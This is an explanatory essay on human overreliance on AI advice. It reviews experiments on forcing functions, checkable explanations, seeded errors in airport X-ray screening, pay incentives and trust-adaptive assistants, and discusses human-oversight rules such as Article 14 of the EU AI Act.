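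In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) recruited 199 people online to test three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI was simulated and explained its suggestions, but it missed the right ingredient in about a quarter of the meals. In one version, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

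The table shows how people chose the ingredient when the AI was wrong, with the three forcing versions combined.

| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing versions | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice. Across all the meals, however, accuracy did not change significantly, presumably because people also rejected more correct suggestions. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

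Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is mainly a correlation in which participants who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. On average, people found the forcing versions more complex but did not like them significantly less (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78). An employer might therefore meet less resistance than the headline finding suggests, at least over a 15-minute session.

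The remedy helped people who enjoy demanding mental work get better at the whole task, choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, but others showed no significant gain. In a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

The clerk's main constraint is time. She couldn't judge every payment in a working day before seeing the program's answer, and if she could, the company would gain little from having the program. She could judge only the largest payments first, or a random few.

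### Making a check cheaper

Developers often add explanations to an AI's answers in the hope that people will notice bad reasoning. In several experiments, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that those explanations took about as much effort to check as the task itself, which would have given people little reason to check them.

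Researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could catch the mistake.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") helped no more than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed the wrong suggestions. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

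In the maze study, the explanation for a wrong answer always contained a visible mistake. A language model can give a wrong answer with a fluent and consistent explanation, so a person may have no visible mistake to catch. The maze results therefore support explanations that point to something a person can quickly check.

Suppose the clerk's program showed each invoice beside the matching line of the order, so that checking a payment took 30 seconds instead of three minutes. A check would then cost about 33 cents instead of $2. If checks still caught nine errors in ten, they would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.04 per cent, down from 0.22 per cent. The program's actual error rate is 0.1 per cent, so it would make sense for her to check every payment, which would take an hour and 40 minutes a day.

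*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with the evidence behind them. The 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI got wrong, and chose whether to use each verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

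The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdict. Overall, they used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. But 83 per cent of the group without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 per cent of the two groups that had one. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for the documents.

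In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on an AI's links to outside sources. Warren and colleagues' own study put the documents in the same window, which may have made people much more willing to look, though participants also had up to five minutes for each claim and little else to do. Because every group had the evidence, the study can't show how much it reduced overreliance. Some participants also found documents with statistics more credible, even though nobody had told them where the documents came from.

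### Letting people see the machine fail

People who have caught a machine making a mistake may take the risk of error more seriously than people who have only heard about it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people who learned to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All of them learned that the aid could be wrong, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training.

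The researchers recorded which readings people looked up before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. People who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but on average they still checked too little. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had been checking least. The experiment was small, and it can't show whether the effect would last through months of correct diagnoses.

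Airports deal with this by repeating the experience. In threat image projection, a system inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs, which are seeded errors in a broad sense, into the images of passengers' bags. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

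In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million false threat images that 728 screeners had seen over four years at a European airport. The system added a false threat to the images of 2.9 per cent of bags. When a screener pressed a button to report a threat, the system showed at once whether it had inserted one. If it had, the screener checked the bag again without the false threat, in case there was also a real one.

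The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who caught more of the false images were more likely to catch these items. About 100 images per person were enough for a reasonably consistent score, if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. If one in a hundred of the clerk's payments contained a seeded error, she would need about 50 working days to see 100 seeded errors.

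This is good evidence that false threats can measure how well someone checks. It doesn't show that they make people check better, because Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners who saw false threats with screeners who saw none. The US airport security agency's page *Threat Image Projection* says the images keep officers focused and attentive, but it doesn't give that comparison either.

Laboratory work makes the claim plausible. Wolfe and colleagues, who had shown that people miss rare targets, reported in 2007 that people caught more of them after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. They improved mainly because they became more willing to report a target, which also means more false alarms. A baggage screener who did the same would send more harmless bags for a manual search.

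The inserted images don't always look real. In a study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged that 24 per cent of a representative sample of these images contained visible flaws from the editing. Someone could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. The theory of paying for seeded errors has the same weakness.

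Baggage screening also differs from the clerk's job because the screeners in the study examined each image themselves, without a machine's verdict to follow. The false threats therefore addressed the rarity of real threats more than trust in a machine. The clerk's closest equivalent would be a wrong "pay" mark on an invoice with two swapped digits, and the airport data can't show how she would respond to it.

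### Paying people to think for themselves

In the chatbot experiments, pay and feedback together made people reject more wrong answers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and IBM that varied what people were paid for. The paper starts from a simple model in which a person can accept an AI's answer without effort or work out their own. Someone slightly more accurate than the AI may still do best by accepting its answer, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

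In the model, a bonus for solving a task independently and correctly removes this distortion if it equals the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. If the effort costs someone the equivalent of 2 pence and they are right half the time, the bonus should be 4 pence.

The researchers gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each one, participants could accept the AI's label or choose one themselves. The first group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen the label themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen the label themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

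| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance but barely changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as statistically significant. But with 60 people in each group, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation would normally be well within chance, and the significance seems to depend on how they weighted the data. The targeted bonus looks more promising on photographs where people usually beat the AI, but that gain also needs to be replicated.

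People with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying the averages gives about 15 correct answers each, compared with about 16 for people with no bonus. The targeted bonus suits work where accuracy matters more than speed.

When every photograph carried a bonus, many people chose to solve it themselves and then entered the AI's label. Some must have honestly agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they had done it for the money. Similarly, a company that paid a clerk for every invoice she opened would probably get many invoices opened, but not necessarily checked.

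### Changing the advice to suit the user's trust

Most remedies treat everyone alike, but some people need a reason to doubt the machine and others need a reason to listen to it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an assistant that adapts to how much its user trusts it. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases. Each person made an initial decision, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

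The researchers looked at cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. When doctors' trust in the AI was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when trust was lower.

Doctors who rejected a correct diagnosis from the AI may have been reasonable to do so. Working alone, the doctors were right about 74 per cent of the time and the AI about 71 per cent, so a doctor who disagreed with it had no strong reason to give way. The doctors also rated their own trust, and they may have trusted the AI less in cases they found unusual.

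The adaptive assistant gave an argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Across the experiments, the arguments made people reject correct advice 13 to 31 per cent less often when trust was low. The reasons for doubt made them accept wrong advice 10 to 23 per cent less often when trust was high. Final accuracy in those moments improved by 8 to 20 per cent. Giving the same explanations all the time helped less, and constantly giving arguments for its answer made the doctors less accurate overall.

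Making people pause for ten seconds when their trust was high reduced overreliance, at least among laypeople answering science questions. Showing the message "AI is thinking" when trust was low had no such benefit. The pause is easy to add and doesn't require an explanation that could be wrong.

Each condition had only 20 doctors, and every participant had to report their trust after each case. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust accurately enough from behaviour alone, so a workplace version would have to keep interrupting people with questions. A seller could also misuse the method by detecting when a customer's trust was falling and supplying a persuasive argument, whether or not the product deserved that trust.

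### Making it easier to object

In December 1978, a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point. Safety investigators recommended teaching captains to use their crews and other crew members to be more assertive. After a NASA workshop in 1979, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question decisions and respond to being questioned.

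Airlines almost everywhere now use this training, but its effect on accidents is hard to measure. In 2001, Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and often behaved differently in simulators. They could not establish that it made flying safer. Airline crashes are so rare that even a useful programme might not visibly reduce them for years, and airlines also improved their aircraft and procedures over the same period.

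Deaths are more common in surgery, which makes it easier to measure whether these methods save lives. In 2010, Neily and colleagues compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had given their surgical teams training based on the methods with 34 that had not yet done so. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others. But the study wasn't randomised, and the trained hospitals began with a somewhat higher death rate, which left them more room to improve.

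A randomised trial in 31 hospitals, which Duclos and colleagues published in 2016, was less encouraging. The share of patients who died or had another major complication fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per cent in hospitals that received the training and from 7.9 to 5.4 per cent in those that did not. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two declines. All the hospitals already used a surgical checklist, so the trial tested what the training added to the checklist.

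There is fairly good evidence that training changes how teams talk, but mixed evidence on whether it saves lives. The main lesson for work with machines may be about how people respond to objections. The lookouts of the *Royal Majesty* reported the lights and the white water, but the officer took no action. If the warehouse manager tells the clerk that the goods never arrived, requiring the clerk to ring the supplier before paying would help more than encouraging the manager to speak up again.

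### Can the law require people to check?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The clerk's payments program would probably fall outside these rules.

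Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Making people aware that they may rely too much on a machine is a weak remedy, on the evidence so far. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law puts too much weight on awareness and on developers, when overreliance also depends on how an employer organises the work. A separate article of the Act requires organisations using high-risk AI systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither that article nor the one on awareness limits how many cases an overseer handles per hour, though a person with too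 many cases can't check them all, however aware they are.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate confirmation matters because a second person at the same screen did not significantly help Skitka's students.

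Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Worse, the rules can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a doubtful risk score can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If that official follows a wrong score, the agency and the software company can then blame the official.

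Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it through a democratic process.

Defenders of oversight rules accept much of his evidence but draw a different conclusion. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that lawmakers should assume overseers are fallible and design oversight accordingly, for example by having several people decide and by holding overseers accountable. On this view, if an exhausted official approves every score, the agency has failed to provide the effective oversight the law requires, which is a reason to enforce the law.

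People in the process can also do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticise careless oversight rules in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), but they point out that a person can give reasons for a decision, treat someone with dignity or take over when a system breaks down. A defendant may value a hearing before a judge even if the judge is no more accurate than the risk score. The minority of bail judges who improved on the algorithm could not do so if the law removed their discretion.

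That reply is strongest where the official has time, independent information and real power to refuse. It does less to answer Green's point about legitimacy, because an agency can claim effective oversight long before anyone finds out whether it has it. Regulators could ask for a test like the ones airports already run. Overseers would face known errors among their ordinary cases, and the agency would publish how many they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.
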